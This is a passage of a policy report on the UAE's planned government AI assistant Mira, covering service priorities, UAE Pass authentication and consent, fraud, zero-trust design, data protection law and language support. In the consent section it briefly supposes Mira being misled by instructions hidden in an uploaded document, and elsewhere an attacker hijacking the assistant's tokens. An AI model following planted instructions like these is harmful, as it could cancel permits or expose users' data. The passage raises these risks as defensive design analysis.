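At the June workshop, officials discussed choosing services by how many people they affect and how ready the work is. The choice would improve if they also considered how many entities have to cooperate and how much harm a mistake would do. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* similarly weighs public value against the risks a government must manage before wide deployment.

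The table applies these tests to five services. The ratings are rough judgements, and measured volumes or error costs could change them.

| Service | Volume | Are the rules clear? | Entities | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a child's school report | High | Yes | Usually one | Low, unless Mira shows another child's record |
| Booking a medical appointment | High | Mostly | Usually one | Usually low, but higher for urgent care |
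| Renewing a citizen's passport and ID | Low | Yes, once official pages agree | One, or two in Dubai | Moderate, but high just before a trip |
| Renewing a resident's permit and ID | High | Yes, if the person's job and family are unchanged | Often several | High |
| Obtaining a work permit for someone abroad | High | Less so | At least two | High |

Volume should be the last factor in choosing which services to redesign. High volume cannot make up for a high risk of harm, because a fault in a busy service affects more people. Redesign should start with the busiest services among those that have clear rules and where mistakes are easy to reverse.

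On that basis, Mira should start with school records, appointments and citizens' documents, and leave new work permits until later. Officials announced a first group of services that fits this fairly well: residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. They did not name work permits, although MOHRE, which issues them, is very busy. MEA Tech Watch's *UAE’s MOHRE completes 16 million AI-powered digital transactions* reports that total for the first half of 2026. The figure may include many kinds of employment service, and the article does not define "AI-powered", so it is weak evidence of how many work permits an agent could handle.

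Residency is the riskiest item on the announced list, because a wrongly rejected renewal could threaten someone's right to stay in the country. But foreigners make up most of the UAE's population, and a launch without residency would offer many of them very little. The government could reduce the risk by starting with residents whose employer and family circumstances have not changed, and sending everyone else to the existing channels. This would fit the older standards, which call for entities to try a prototype on a limited group, such as customers at one centre or in one emirate, before expanding it.

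The March opening will also depend heavily on ICP, which handles residency, identity documents and passports. ICP's app already processes residence permits and identity cards in one request, so for many foreign residents two of the five announced areas are one service. Relying on one experienced authority should make the launch easier to coordinate, but if ICP connects late, Mira may open with only education and healthcare, the two areas that officials have described least precisely.

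## Confirming who the user is and what Mira may do

Before a government entity renews a permit or takes a payment through Mira, it has to confirm that the request comes from the right person and that she wants it done. UAE Pass, the national digital identity, is already a well-established way to check who is making a request. It is less clear how well it can check that the person wants the action taken, because it launched in 2018, when people still filled in and submitted every form themselves.

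### How UAE Pass works

UAE Pass is a phone app developed jointly by Digital Dubai, the federal telecoms and digital government regulator (TDRA) and Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement. It had 7.2 million registered users in February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UAE Pass gets security enhancement, new uses as digital ID adoption soars*, and more than 12 million in July 2026, according to Aletihad's *World Economic Forum recognises UAE PASS as global digital government model* (2026). The country's population, including children, is only about 11 to 12 million, so the 12 million figure probably includes visitors, people who have left and unverified accounts. It is a poor guide to how many residents could use Mira in March.

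To enrol, a resident downloads the UAE Pass app and scans her Emirates ID, and the app fills in her name, date of birth, nationality and ID number. She confirms her phone number and email address with one-time passwords and chooses a PIN. The app then scans her face and compares it with government records, according to Gulf News's *How to use UAE Pass to access 5,000 government and private services*. She then sets a password for digital signatures, according to ICP's *What is the UAE Pass?*. Registration used to take 20 minutes and require a visit to a service centre, but the face scan cut it to less than five minutes, according to the UAE Government's *The UAE Pass app*.

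Enrolment ties a checked identity to something the user holds or knows, here mainly a phone and PIN. The Central Bank of the UAE calls this step "binding" in *Identity Proofing and Enrollment*. Afterwards, most services rely on the phone and PIN without checking the user's face again, so anyone who controls both can usually pass as the user.

Some accounts have weaker checks behind them. UAE PASS's *User Account Types*, part of the operators' documentation for developers, describes three levels:

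- A basic account has a confirmed phone number and email address but no identity check. It cannot sign documents.
- An advanced account relies on an Emirates ID PIN or an older government login. It signs with a four-digit PIN.
- A qualified account requires a face or fingerprint check. It signs with a longer password and is the only level that can add documents to the app.

People can sign in with any of the three account levels, so Mira would have to check each user's level and limit those with basic accounts to general information.

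To sign in to a website, the user types her phone number, email address or Emirates ID number. The website shows a code, her phone receives a notification, and she picks the matching code in the UAE Pass app. UAE Pass then issues the website an access token, a string of characters that the website uses to request her profile. The profile includes her name, nationality and Emirates ID number, according to UAE Pass. The token expires after an hour.

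The app also has a digital vault that stores official documents, which she can share with services that request them. The operators are upgrading the vault's blockchain, the shared record that makes changes traceable, as Macdonald (2026) reports in *UAE Pass digital vault gets blockchain infrastructure upgrade*. Another feature lets one organisation request a document from another with her approval. In the salary certificate example in UAE PASS's *Introduction* to the feature, the employer's system sends a request to the employee's app, and she can approve or decline it. The app keeps a history of these requests, according to UAE PASS's *Scope & Limitations*.

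Signing a document uses a different token from signing in. The service must first sign the user in, to confirm that the signer is the same person. It then uploads the document, the user approves it with her signing PIN or password, and the service collects the signed file. The file can carry a timestamp and proof that her signing certificate was valid at the time, so someone can still check the signature years later.

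Gulf News describes these signatures as legally valid. Under the UAE's 2021 law on electronic transactions and trust services, a qualified electronic signature has the same force as a handwritten one. An advanced signature can also have legal effect, but someone relying on it may have more to prove in a dispute. If UAE Pass uses "qualified" as the law does, a signature from a qualified account should be enough for most government transactions.

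### What officials have said about Mira and UAE Pass

Sheikh Mohammed promised that Mira would identify the customer. Officials do not appear to have said that it will use UAE Pass, but it almost certainly will. U-Ask already uses UAE Pass for authentication, and the UAE Design System, which sets rules for government websites, makes it the primary way to sign in. Government entities need approval to offer any other method. Building a second national identity system just for Mira would also be expensive and give users another account to protect.

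Officials have not yet said publicly whether users will have to sign in for every conversation, how long Mira will stay signed in, or which actions will need a signature.

### Why signing in is not enough

Suppose a father living in Dubai signs in and types, "We're moving in June, please sort out my daughter's residence permit." The permit expires in May and he wants to renew it. Mira takes the message to mean that the family is leaving the country and prepares a cancellation.

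Authentication establishes who the user is, and UAE Pass has correctly identified the father. Authorisation establishes what he may do. If he sponsors his daughter's residence, the immigration authority's records will show that he may renew or cancel her permit. Delegation establishes what he has allowed Mira to do for him, and he has not allowed it to cancel anything.

With an ordinary app, the third question hardly comes up. The father would have to open the cancellation form, fill it in and submit it himself, so the authority could reasonably treat the form as his decision. When Mira submits the form, the authority receives a correctly completed request from a user with a valid sign-in and the right to make it, and nothing in the request shows that he wanted a renewal.

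The authority needs evidence, separate from the sign-in token, that he approved this cancellation. The token only gives access to his profile, and he obtained it before telling Mira what he wanted.

UAE Pass's document-sharing requests are a useful model for approving actions. Each request includes the name of the organisation asking and a list of the documents, although stating a purpose is optional, according to UAE PASS's *Send Consent Request*. A request to approve an action could read "Cancel your daughter's residence permit", followed by the permit number, and the father would probably notice the word "cancel".

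Bin Bishr argues in *Mira is a milestone* (2026) that people should control their AI agents. For that control to work, the approval message should appear in the UAE Pass app, with wording from the authority's system. If Mira wrote the message, it could describe a cancellation as a renewal, but the authority's system would describe the request it had received. The authority's wording would also help if instructions hidden in an uploaded document had misled Mira.

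UAE Pass uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for access tokens. A 2020 extension lets a token identify both the user and the program acting for him, so an authority could distinguish Mira's requests from the father's. A 2023 extension lets a program ask for permission to carry out one specific transaction, such as a payment of a set amount. It is unclear whether UAE Pass supports either extension.

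### How often Mira should ask for approval

The August design guide calls for consent before an assistant acts. Entities could have Mira ask before each action, ask once for a whole transaction, or act under a standing permission that the user gives in advance for a type of task. The table compares these options for three tasks.

| Task | Approve each action | Approve the whole transaction | Standing permission |
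|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a medical appointment | Slow, and someone else may take the slot | Works well once the user has chosen a time | Reasonable for routine visits |
| Paying a traffic fine | Extra prompts for looking up the fine and the car | Works well if the user sees the reason and amount | Reasonable below a set limit, with notice before payment |
| Cancelling a residence permit | Several prompts could hide the important one | Suitable with a clear warning and an extra identity check | Too risky |

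People stop reading approval prompts once they become routine, so requiring approval for each action is less safe than it sounds. If a mother renews permits for a family of five and each renewal takes six actions, she would receive 30 prompts. By the twentieth, she would probably be approving them without reading, including any that contained a mistake.

Asking the user to approve the whole transaction once is a better default, for example when renewing a passport. Mira should ask again if something important changes, such as a rise in the fee or a different family member's name on the application.

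Standing permission saves the most time. A patient could let Mira book routine check-ups on any weekday morning, and could usually move the appointment if Mira chose a bad time. The same permission should not cover a specialist appointment that the patient had waited months for, because losing it could delay treatment.

Payments need tighter limits. A driver might let Mira pay fines of up to 300 dirhams (about $82) for the next six months. Mira should still tell him a few days before paying, because he may want to dispute the fine or may not have been driving. Automatic payment is useful for someone who often forgets to pay, but adds little for someone who gets one fine a year.

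Someone whose residence permit is cancelled could lose the right to live or work in the country, and few people cancel one often. Asking for a fresh approval each time would therefore be a small inconvenience compared with the harm it could prevent. UAE Pass also offers a face check for individual transactions, which Emirates 24/7's *UAE PASS* describes as an optional layer of security. UAE PASS's *Generic Implementation Guidelines* requires the service to confirm that the person who passed the face check is the one who signed in, and to stop the transaction if not. A match would show that the father was holding the phone, but he could still have approved the cancellation without reading it.

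To help with that, the authority could wait 24 hours before cancelling a permit and message the holder as well as the sponsor. Some employees need a quick cancellation to start a new job, so employees should be able to waive the delay.

### Acting for someone else

UAE Pass accounts belong to individuals. After sign-in, each service decides whether the user may also act for a company or a relative, according to UAE Pass's *FAQ*. In one of its examples, a health ministry service looks up the user's Emirates ID number in its list of company representatives, then lets her choose whether to act for herself or for the company. In another, a user submits evidence that he represents a company and waits for a municipality to approve it.

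This arrangement could cause trouble for Mira, which has to work with dozens of federal entities. Suppose a company's human resources manager leaves, and the company removes her from the labour ministry's list but forgets the health ministry's. With separate websites, she would have to visit the health ministry's to misuse her old access. If Mira checked every list for her, it might offer her the company's health services even if she hadn't looked for them.

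A shared register would let the company remove her everywhere at once. But a wrong entry would affect every entity, so companies would need a quick way to correct it. The government does not appear to have announced such a register for Mira.

Employers also need their workers' consent for some actions, as with the contract for the accountant from Jordan. Ata reports that visitors to Mira Lab can already try issuing and renewing employment contracts, so this issue could come up early.

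The government's existing family records are not always enough to confirm what a parent may do for a child. A record that a man is a child's father may not show who has custody after a divorce, or whether both parents must agree to a new passport. If custody or the need for consent is unclear from the records, Mira should pass the case to an employee. A parent's permission to act should also end automatically when the child becomes an adult.

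The hardest cases involve carers, because a person with dementia, for example, may be unable to approve a request or understand a warning. UAE PASS suggests that services record an authorised representative and let that person choose "Representing a dependent" after signing in. Without an official option, a son caring for his father will probably use his father's phone and PIN. The records would then show that the father made every request himself, so it would be hard to investigate if money went missing.

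The son does not need the same powers as his father. He could be allowed to book appointments and renew an identity card, but need approval from an official or another relative to change the bank account that receives the pension. This would inconvenience many honest carers, but a stolen pension could be hard to recover.

### People who cannot use UAE Pass

People who cannot complete the face scan in the app, for example because their camera is broken, can verify their accounts at kiosks around the country, according to the UAE Government. They can also register at a service outlet. Neither option helps people without a suitable phone, because the app requires an iPhone or Android phone.

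New arrivals may need government services before they have an Emirates ID. Visitors can verify a UAE PASS account with a passport or an identity card from another Gulf country, but their profiles contain different information from residents' profiles, and each service decides how to handle them. The accountant in Amman could therefore have a verified account that some of Mira's services do not accept.

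UAE PASS also tells services to give older people and minors other means of access, such as a service counter or help at home, which will still matter after Mira opens.

### Fraud against UAE Pass users

UAE authorities have warned residents about callers who pose as officials and ask them to share a one-time password or approve a UAE Pass request. The government does not appear to publish how many accounts fraudsters have taken over this way.

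A fraudster can exploit the sign-in process by entering the victim's phone number on a government website, which sends a notification to her phone. If she only had to tap "approve", she might do so out of habit. By April 2024, UAE Pass had added the matching code for websites, so she now has to choose the code shown on the fraudster's screen. He can still phone her, claim to be from the police and tell her which code to choose.

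UAE Pass handles about 1.5 million transactions a day, according to *UAE PASS evolving toward a smarter, people-first future* (Alzaabi, 2025), so even a tiny fraud rate would affect many people. At a hypothetical rate of one in a million, there would be about 550 fraudulent transactions a year.

Mira could make each successful fraud worse. A fraudster who gets into one ministry's website could use only that ministry's services, but one who gets into Mira might be able to ask it to find everything the victim is entitled to. Criminals could also build a fake Mira that asks for a code during a convincing conversation.

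The real Mira should never ask for a code or password in the chat, so that users can treat any such request as fraud. The UAE Pass notification should name the service and the action in plain language. A face check for high-risk actions would stop someone who had only the phone and PIN, though not a caller who persuaded the victim to look into the camera. Users should also be able to freeze Mira's access easily if they suspect something is wrong.

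### What the Zero Trust policy could require

Gulf News reported that the Cabinet meeting that reviewed Mira's rollout also approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy. The government does not appear to have published the policy's contents. "Zero trust" usually means that a system checks every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network, and gives the sender only the access it needs. The US standards body NIST described this approach in a widely used 2020 guide.

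Zero trust would matter for Mira because one request may pass through several systems. The father's request might go from Mira's front assistant to the National AI Gateway and then to an agent run by the immigration authority. Under zero trust, that agent would check which program had sent the request, which user it was for, whether the token was still valid and whether the permission covered this action. Without zero trust, it might accept anything the gateway sent.

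UAE Pass already handles part of this with a tool that services can use to check whether a token is active and which program received it. UAE Pass requires services to reject inactive tokens, but checking what a token covers is optional. The new policy could make that check compulsory for any agent that changes a government record.

The policy would probably also prevent Mira from holding one permanent key to every entity's systems. Mira would get a separate, short-lived token for each task, so it could not use a token for booking appointments to cancel a permit. An attacker who took over the front assistant could misuse the tokens active at the time, but could not access every service for every user.

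Short-lived permissions are awkward for services that take days. A work permit application, for example, will outlast a one-hour token, and asking the employer to sign in every hour would be impractical. The labour ministry could instead record the employer's approval when it accepts the application, then finish its part without Mira's token. Mira would need new permission only to change or withdraw the application.

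If every system has to check with UAE Pass before acting, requests will take slightly longer, and an outage at UAE Pass could stop them all. The checks also catch mistakes only if the permission describes the task precisely enough. If the father's permission covered "residence permit services" in general, every check would approve the mistaken cancellation. The authority's system would reject the cancellation only if the permission were limited to renewal.

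## Collecting and protecting the user's data

Mira can prepare people's documents for them only if the government already has those documents and lets Mira use them. Reusing them will save users a lot of typing and uploading, but it also means that one assistant could handle data about a person's health, family, job and immigration status. The UAE's general data protection law exempts the government bodies that hold those records.

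### Asking once and sharing the answer

The once-only principle works only if entities agree on whose copy of a person's information is right. When a resident moves to a new flat and tells the identity authority, the health ministry may still have her old address, and the labour ministry may have a different one supplied by her employer. One entity's record has to be the official one, and the other entities have to look up her address in it.

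The Cabinet approved two data policies in April 2026. The digital records policy makes digital records the official source of core data and provides for a guide to those records and continuous checks on their quality. The data-sharing policy sets rules for collecting data once and using it across entities, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The data-sharing policy covers federal and local government and the private sector. The Cabinet did not announce which companies could receive people's data or whether people could refuse.

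Sharing data has some privacy benefits, because people no longer need to send copies of their passport to one office after another. But it also lets entities use information for purposes its owner did not expect. A patient who gives a hospital her phone number for reminders may not want the immigration authority to have it. Sharing can also spread mistakes. A wrong date of birth in the official record could delay a person's passport, insurance and pension until someone corrects it.

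### Booking one medical appointment

Healthcare is among the first services due in March. A woman in Ajman with diabetes might ask Mira for a specialist appointment next week, after four o'clock. The government has not published how data will move through Mira, so the table shows a likely arrangement and the minimum data Mira would need.

| Item | Who probably holds and sends it | What Mira needs to see | What Mira should keep |
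|---|---|---|---|
| Name and Emirates ID number | UAE Pass, at sign-in | Both, to find the right patient | The ID number, with the booking |
| Her message | She types it herself | The specialty and the times she can come | The text, for a short period in case of a dispute |
| Referral | Her clinic or a shared health records system | Whether she has a valid one | Nothing |
| Insurance | Her insurer | Whether it covers the visit, and what she must pay | Nothing |
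| Free appointments | The hospital's booking system | Times and places | Nothing |
| Diagnosis, test results and medicines | The hospital or a shared health records system | Nothing | Nothing |
| Confirmed booking | The hospital | Time, place and reference number | All three until the appointment, then the reference number |

Mira needs only a short answer about the referral and the insurance. A referral letter might describe her complications and list her medicines, but the hospital can confirm that she has a valid referral without sending the letter. Limiting the reply in this way may take extra work, because an existing connection built for hospital staff could return her whole file.

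The information in a user's message is hard to limit because people type whatever seems relevant. A woman booking a hospital appointment might mention that she is pregnant and has not told her family. Mira cannot avoid receiving these details, but it can leave them out of the booking request unless the hospital needs them to choose the right appointment.

### The 2021 data protection law

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (Decree-Law 45 of 2021) is the main federal law on personal data and contains many of the protections that Mira's users would want. It requires organisations to collect data for a clear purpose, limit it to what that purpose requires and not keep it in identifiable form once that purpose is met. People can ask what data an organisation is processing, have mistakes corrected and, in some cases, object to automated decisions.

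However, Article 2 excludes "Government Data" and "Governmental entities which control or process Personal Data". The identity authority and the health ministry are governmental entities, so a resident cannot use this law to make them show her the data Mira has collected or delete it.

How the law applies to companies that help run Mira is less clear. State ownership alone does not exempt a company, because the law's definition of an establishment includes government-owned companies. A cloud provider handling patients' messages for a ministry would normally be a "processor", which must secure the data and erase it when the work ends. But those messages might also be government data, a term the law uses without defining. Unless a regulator or court settles this, the ministry's contract with the provider may protect patients more reliably than the law does.

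The law is also incomplete for the organisations it does cover. The Cabinet was supposed to issue regulations within six months of September 2021 but had not done so by mid-2026, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) describes enforcement as "elusive" and explains that the rules on people's rights, transfers abroad and breach notifications all need the regulations to work in practice. Organisations' six-month period to comply starts only once the regulations are issued.

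Other laws still apply to government employees. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data and Cybersecurity Laws* (2025) lists the penal code and the cybercrime law among the main federal laws on data. Prosecutors can use these against an employee who leaks a file or a criminal who breaks into a database. They are much less useful for deciding how much data Mira should collect or when to delete it.

### Stronger rules for health data

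Health data has its own law, which has no general exemption for government. The UAE Government's *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019* (2019) applies to all uses of information technology in healthcare, including in free zones. It covers bodies that provide electronic health services, so it very probably applies to Mira's appointment bookings. This would give the woman in Ajman more legal protection for the data about her diabetes appointment than for the data about her residence permit.

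Under the health law, only authorised people may use the country's central health data system, and they may handle only the information their task requires. Anyone who handles patient information must keep it confidential and needs the patient's written approval to use it for anything other than health. The law allows exceptions for insurers checking claims, research that hides patients' identities, public health, inspections and requests from judicial authorities. A 2020 Cabinet decision added consent and approval requirements for disclosing health information, according to JD Supra's *Cabinet Decision No. 32/2020*.

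The law also bans storing or processing data about UAE health services abroad unless the health authority permits it. Violations carry a fine of 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (about $136,000 to $191,000). This restricts the choice of AI model, because a model in a foreign data centre would process the patient's message abroad. FedAI could avoid the problem by running a model inside the country. The government's AI strategy allows a tenth of systems to be outside secure government infrastructure, but systems that handle health data should not be among them.

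The law requires health data to be kept for at least 25 years after the patient's last procedure. This makes sense for medical records, which a doctor may need decades later, but much less for a chat about which afternoon a patient is free. The hospital could keep the official record of the booking while Mira keeps its own copy only temporarily. The health ministry should confirm before March that the law allows this, or a cautious official may decide to keep every conversation for 25 years.

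### What changed in 2026

In May the Cabinet approved drafting a federal law on AI in healthcare, which will cover health data governance and patients' rights, according to the Dubai Media Office. The government does not appear to have issued the law yet. If it does so before Mira's health services open, the law could settle the question of data retention.

In June the government announced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which takes over the UAE Data Office, the body created to supervise data protection. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) gave that office financial and administrative independence and the power to investigate violations and receive complaints. The new authority has a much wider role, which, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, includes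 managing the sharing of government data and overseeing the design and delivery of digital services.

This creates a conflict of interest. The authority will have targets for getting entities to share data, and may also have to investigate complaints that they shared too much. Al Tamimi & Company notes that the authority's practical significance will depend on whether it receives rule-making, supervisory or enforcement powers. Creating the authority does not by itself remove the 2021 law's exemption for government.

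A new decree-law on AI in federal entities, announced on 8 December, fills part of that gap. Al Bayan reports that entities may give AI systems data only for an authorised purpose, and must respect its classification and any restrictions on sharing it. They must also prevent unauthorised access, use, disclosure and changes. The law also covers people and companies that entities entrust with related government work. Al Amir (2026) adds in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that entities must assess the risks before and during use.

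The decree-law exempts uses that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, with no independent ability to act. Mira as a whole can act, so it should be covered. It is less clear whether the law applies when the woman in Ajman only asks which clinics treat diabetes, even though she reveals the same condition as when she books. The accounts by Al Bayan and Al Amir also mention no right to see or delete the data an AI system has used, and no limit on how long entities may keep it. The Cabinet still has to issue general regulations under the law and could add both.

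### One central store or separate requests

The government could copy everyone's records into one central store for Mira, or leave them with the entities that hold them and have Mira fetch each record when needed.

A central store would be faster because Mira would search only one database, whereas the speed of fetching data from separate systems depends on the slowest one. If a booking needs six systems, and each replies within a second 99 per cent of the time, all six will do so only about 94 per cent of the time (0.99⁶). But few patients would mind waiting a few extra seconds for an appointment, so speed is a weak reason to copy millions of files.

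The risk of a breach is a much stronger reason not to keep users' data in a central store. In 2018 attackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from a database at SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public healthcare institutions, along with outpatient prescription records for about 160,000 of them. A central store for Mira could combine health data with immigration, family and employment records, so a similar attack would reveal more about each person.

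An attacker who took over Mira could still request one file after another, but the hospitals could limit how fast Mira fetches them. At ten files a second, the attacker would get 36,000 in an hour, which would be a serious breach but far smaller than the loss of a national database. Short-lived tokens for each patient would limit the damage further.

The choice is less clear for auditing. A central store has one log, which investigators can search quickly, but whoever runs the store may be able to alter it. If Mira instead fetches data from a hospital, both systems keep a record, so an auditor can compare what Mira requested with what the hospital sent. Both systems need to record the same request number, or somebody will have to match thousands of entries by time.

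The existing policies suggest that Mira will mostly fetch data. An API-First Policy already requires federal entities to build systems that can connect quickly with others, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs Cabinet meeting*. The digital records policy also works better with fetching, since a copy in a central store can go out of date. But the health law provides for its own central system, and the new authority will run national data platforms to inform government decisions. Large collections of data will therefore exist whichever method Mira uses, but fetching avoids creating another.

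### Keeping less data for less time

Data minimisation means collecting and using only what a task needs, such as checking whether a referral is valid instead of requesting the letter. It applies to what Mira keeps as well as what it fetches. Without a limit on what is kept, Mira's chat history could accidentally become a central store of personal data. A few years of one person's messages might show when she lost her job, fell ill and got divorced, even if Mira had never copied an official file.

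Deleting everything immediately would leave a patient unable to show what she asked for if Mira booked the wrong day. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full conversation for about 90 days, and after that only the request number, the time, the action and her approval. Residence permit records may need to be kept longer, because a mistake might not be noticed until the next renewal.

The government also needs to decide whether suppliers can use conversations to train AI models. Deleting a chat from Mira's history would not undo any training already done with it. Officials do not appear to have announced a rule on this.

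An access log records who opened which file, when and for what request. The 2021 law requires the organisations it covers to record who is authorised to access personal data, but a list of 500 authorised employees would not show which of them looked up a neighbour. The log also needs protection, since an entry showing that Mira contacted a diabetes clinic suggests that the patient has diabetes.

Logs are more useful when people can see the entries about themselves. Estonia has an online tool, covering many government bodies, that shows residents when their data was looked up. The UAE Pass app already keeps a history of document-sharing requests, so the government could add Mira's lookups to it. A patient who had booked only one appointment might then notice an unexplained lookup and report it.

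### Surveillance concerns

Human rights organisations have criticised surveillance in the UAE for years, and Human Rights Watch has described extensive monitoring of public spaces, internet activity and personal devices. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to install Pegasus spyware on the iPhone of the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, and thought the UAE government was probably responsible. In 2019 Reuters reported that former US intelligence operatives had helped the UAE hack the devices of activists and foreign leaders. In 2021 the UAE's foreign ministry called allegations that the country had used Pegasus against journalists and other individuals "categorically false".

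ToTok, a messaging app that was popular in the UAE, is the closest comparison with Mira because people chose to install it. The New York Times reported in December 2019 that US officials believed the UAE government was using the app to spy on users, which one of its creators denied. The Associated Press reported links between ToTok and G42, now one of FedAI's partners. Those links are a good reason for the government to announce which company will handle Mira's data, though they do not show that it will be G42.

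These criticisms are all about earlier systems. Mira is only weeks old as a public project, and no major human rights organisation appears to have assessed it. It also differs from spyware, because users will give it information knowingly and the government already holds many of the records it will use. Mira would add users' conversations with it and the ability to search one person's dealings with dozens of entities in one place.

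Like the earlier systems, Mira raises concerns about how far the law limits the state. The 2021 law excludes personal data held by security and judicial authorities, and the health law lets judicial authorities request patient information. Even people with nothing to hide from the police may be cautious. For example, a domestic worker might not ask Mira how to report unpaid wages if she thinks immigration officials could read the question.

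In August, Emarat Al Youm covered a UAE parliamentary report that found no clear national framework for using AI tools in statistics and described this as a possible risk to data security. The report was about statistics, not Mira, but it suggests that the rules were lagging behind the technology in at least one area of government.

The UAE Government's summary of the design guide includes privacy protection, and the data-sharing policy commits to privacy and information security. The government's *Data protection laws* also cites Article 31 of the Constitution, which guarantees the confidentiality of communications "in accordance with the law", so other laws can limit it. These stated safeguards don't settle the main question about surveillance, which the government could answer by announcing whether security agencies can search Mira's conversations, whose approval they need and how often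 they search them.

### Documents for an outside check

The table lists the documents that would be most useful to an outsider judging the safeguards, and their status in early December 2026.

| Document | What it would let an outsider check | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 data law and 2019 health law | Which bodies and data each law covers | Yes |
| Regulations under the 2021 law | How companies must handle rights, breaches and transfers abroad | Not issued by mid-2026 |
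| Full April policies on records and data sharing | Who may receive data, and for what purposes | Apparently only in summary |
| December decree-law on AI | The exact exemptions and duties | Announced, but the full text does not appear to be public |
| Cabinet regulations under the decree-law | Detailed requirements for systems such as Mira | Still to come |
| Design guide | What entities must do about consent and privacy | Yes, in Arabic |
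| Mira's privacy notice and retention periods | What it collects, who receives it and when it deletes it | Apparently not |
| Mira's risk assessment and an independent security audit | Whether the protections work | Apparently not |
| Supplier contracts, or a summary of their data terms | Where data goes, and whether suppliers can train on it | Apparently not |
| Figures on requests from security and judicial authorities | How often they obtain users' data | Apparently not |

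The government has good reason to withhold parts of the audit and the contracts, because details of a weakness could help attackers. That reason does not apply to the privacy notice and the retention periods, which users will need by March, before they tell Mira about their health.

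## Understanding requests in many languages

Officials have promised that people will be able to use Mira in their own language, but they do not appear to have published a list of supported languages. The promise is ambitious because most residents come from abroad and the government works mainly in Arabic and English.

### Who lives in the UAE and what they speak

The federal statistics centre put the population at about 11.3 million in 2024. The government does not regularly publish a breakdown by nationality, so most figures for foreign communities come from their embassies and home governments. The table gives rough recent estimates.

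| Community | Approximate size | Common languages |
|---|---|---|
| Indians | 3.6 million in an Indian foreign ministry table, and over 4 million according to Indian diplomats | Hindi, Malayalam, Tamil, Urdu and others |
| Pakistanis | More than 1.5 million | Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto |
| Emiratis | 948,000 in mid-2010, the last official figure | Arabic |
| Bangladeshis | 700,000 to 1 million | Bengali |
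| Filipinos | 700,000 to 1 million | Tagalog and other Philippine languages, English |

Nationality is only a loose guide to language. The Kerala Migration Survey estimated in 2018 that about 830,000 people from the Indian state of Kerala lived in the UAE. Most of them would speak Malayalam, which is unrelated to Hindi, so an assistant that handled Hindi well could still fail to understand many Indians.

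Many residents also speak some English or Arabic, but no official survey appears to show how many could use either for government business. Someone who speaks enough English to serve customers in a shop may not know the difference between cancelling a permit and letting it expire.

### What officials have promised

In his post on 23 November, Sheikh Mohammed wrote that customers could talk to Mira in their "simple language", according to the Arabic text published by Al Bayan. That phrase could equally mean everyday words or a mother tongue. He was clearer two days later, when he said people would "speak to the government in their own language", according to Gulf News.

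Two outlets named specific languages. TAG 91.1's *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services* lists English, Arabic and Tagalog. *UAE to launch Urdu-speaking AI assistant Meera for government services in March* (Ali, 2026) adds Urdu. Neither attributes its list to a named official. TAG 91.1 is a radio station for Filipinos and Ali wrote for the Pakistan Times, so each named the language its audience would care about. Arabic and English are close to certain, and Tagalog and Urdu are likely. Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali are unconfirmed, though it would be strange to leave out the main languages of the largest foreign community.

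In 2015 the Emirates Identity Authority, whose work ICP later took over, planned to add Urdu, Malayalam, Mandarin, Tagalog and Russian to its Arabic and English website. *Eida website has languages of your choice* (Shaaban and Hoath, 2015) reports that the authority based its choice on who visited the site, which services they looked at and what they asked about. Mira's team could choose languages the same way, but visitor figures will undercount people who gave up because they could not read the site.

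The words "speak" and "talk" suggest that Mira will accept speech, and U-Ask already takes voice messages, but officials have not said whether voice will work in March or in every language. An assistant can speak a language without understanding it well. Saeed, an AI persona that presents a Dubai authority's messages, can communicate in Arabic, English, Urdu and Chinese, according to Dubai Municipality's *Saeed, AI-powered digital persona launched*. Reading out a prepared Urdu message is much easier than working out what an Urdu speaker wants. Translating replies, as U-Ask does, is also much easier than understanding requests.

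### From a voice message to a filed request

Suppose a Pakistani father sends a voice message in Urdu: "My son Muhammad was born on the third of April and he needs an identity card." Mira's design is not public, but an assistant would normally handle the message in four stages:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. If the father had typed, Mira could skip this stage.
2. A language model identifies the service. Here it is a first Emirates ID for a newborn, not a renewal or a replacement.
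3. The model extracts the details that the form needs, such as the child's name and date of birth, and puts them in the right fields.
4. Mira replies in Urdu with what it is about to file, and asks the father to approve it.

Some newer models work directly from sound, which combines the first two stages. This can preserve information a transcript loses, such as a pause or a stressed word, but it also makes mistakes harder to trace. With a transcript, an engineer can see whether the software transcribed "third" incorrectly or put the correct date in the wrong field.

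If Mira chose the wrong service, the father would probably realise when he read the reply. A mistake in a date is easier to miss. If the form showed 03/04, he might read it as 3 April while the authority's system processed it as 4 March. Writing the month as a word would prevent this.

Names are even harder, because Arabic and South Asian names can be spelled many ways in Latin letters. The UAE's president and prime minister have the same first name in Arabic, but TAG 91.1 spells one Mohamed and the other Mohammed, as is usual in English. The Pakistan Times spells Mira's own name Meera, and Al Bayan has spelled it with two different final letters in Arabic. A search for an exact match would miss some of these spellings.

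Mira should therefore avoid using a spoken name to find a record. Once the father signs in, Mira has his Emirates ID number and can use it to look for the child's birth record. If the child already has a passport, Mira should copy the Latin spelling from it. Otherwise, it should show the father its proposed spelling and let him correct it, because a mismatch between the child's identity card and passport could cause trouble for years.

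### Which visa?

A woman from Kerala manages a shop in Ajman. Her employer sponsors her residence, and her mother is visiting from India. In late March she types in Malayalam, "Renew my visa." People in the UAE use "visa" for several different documents, including these three:

| What she might mean | Who decides | Who normally applies | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her residence permit | ICP | Her employer, as sponsor | It expires on 20 May |
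| Her work permit | MOHRE, the labour ministry | Her employer | It also expires in May |
| A longer stay for her mother | ICP | The visitor, her host or a travel agent | Her mother's stay ends on 2 April |

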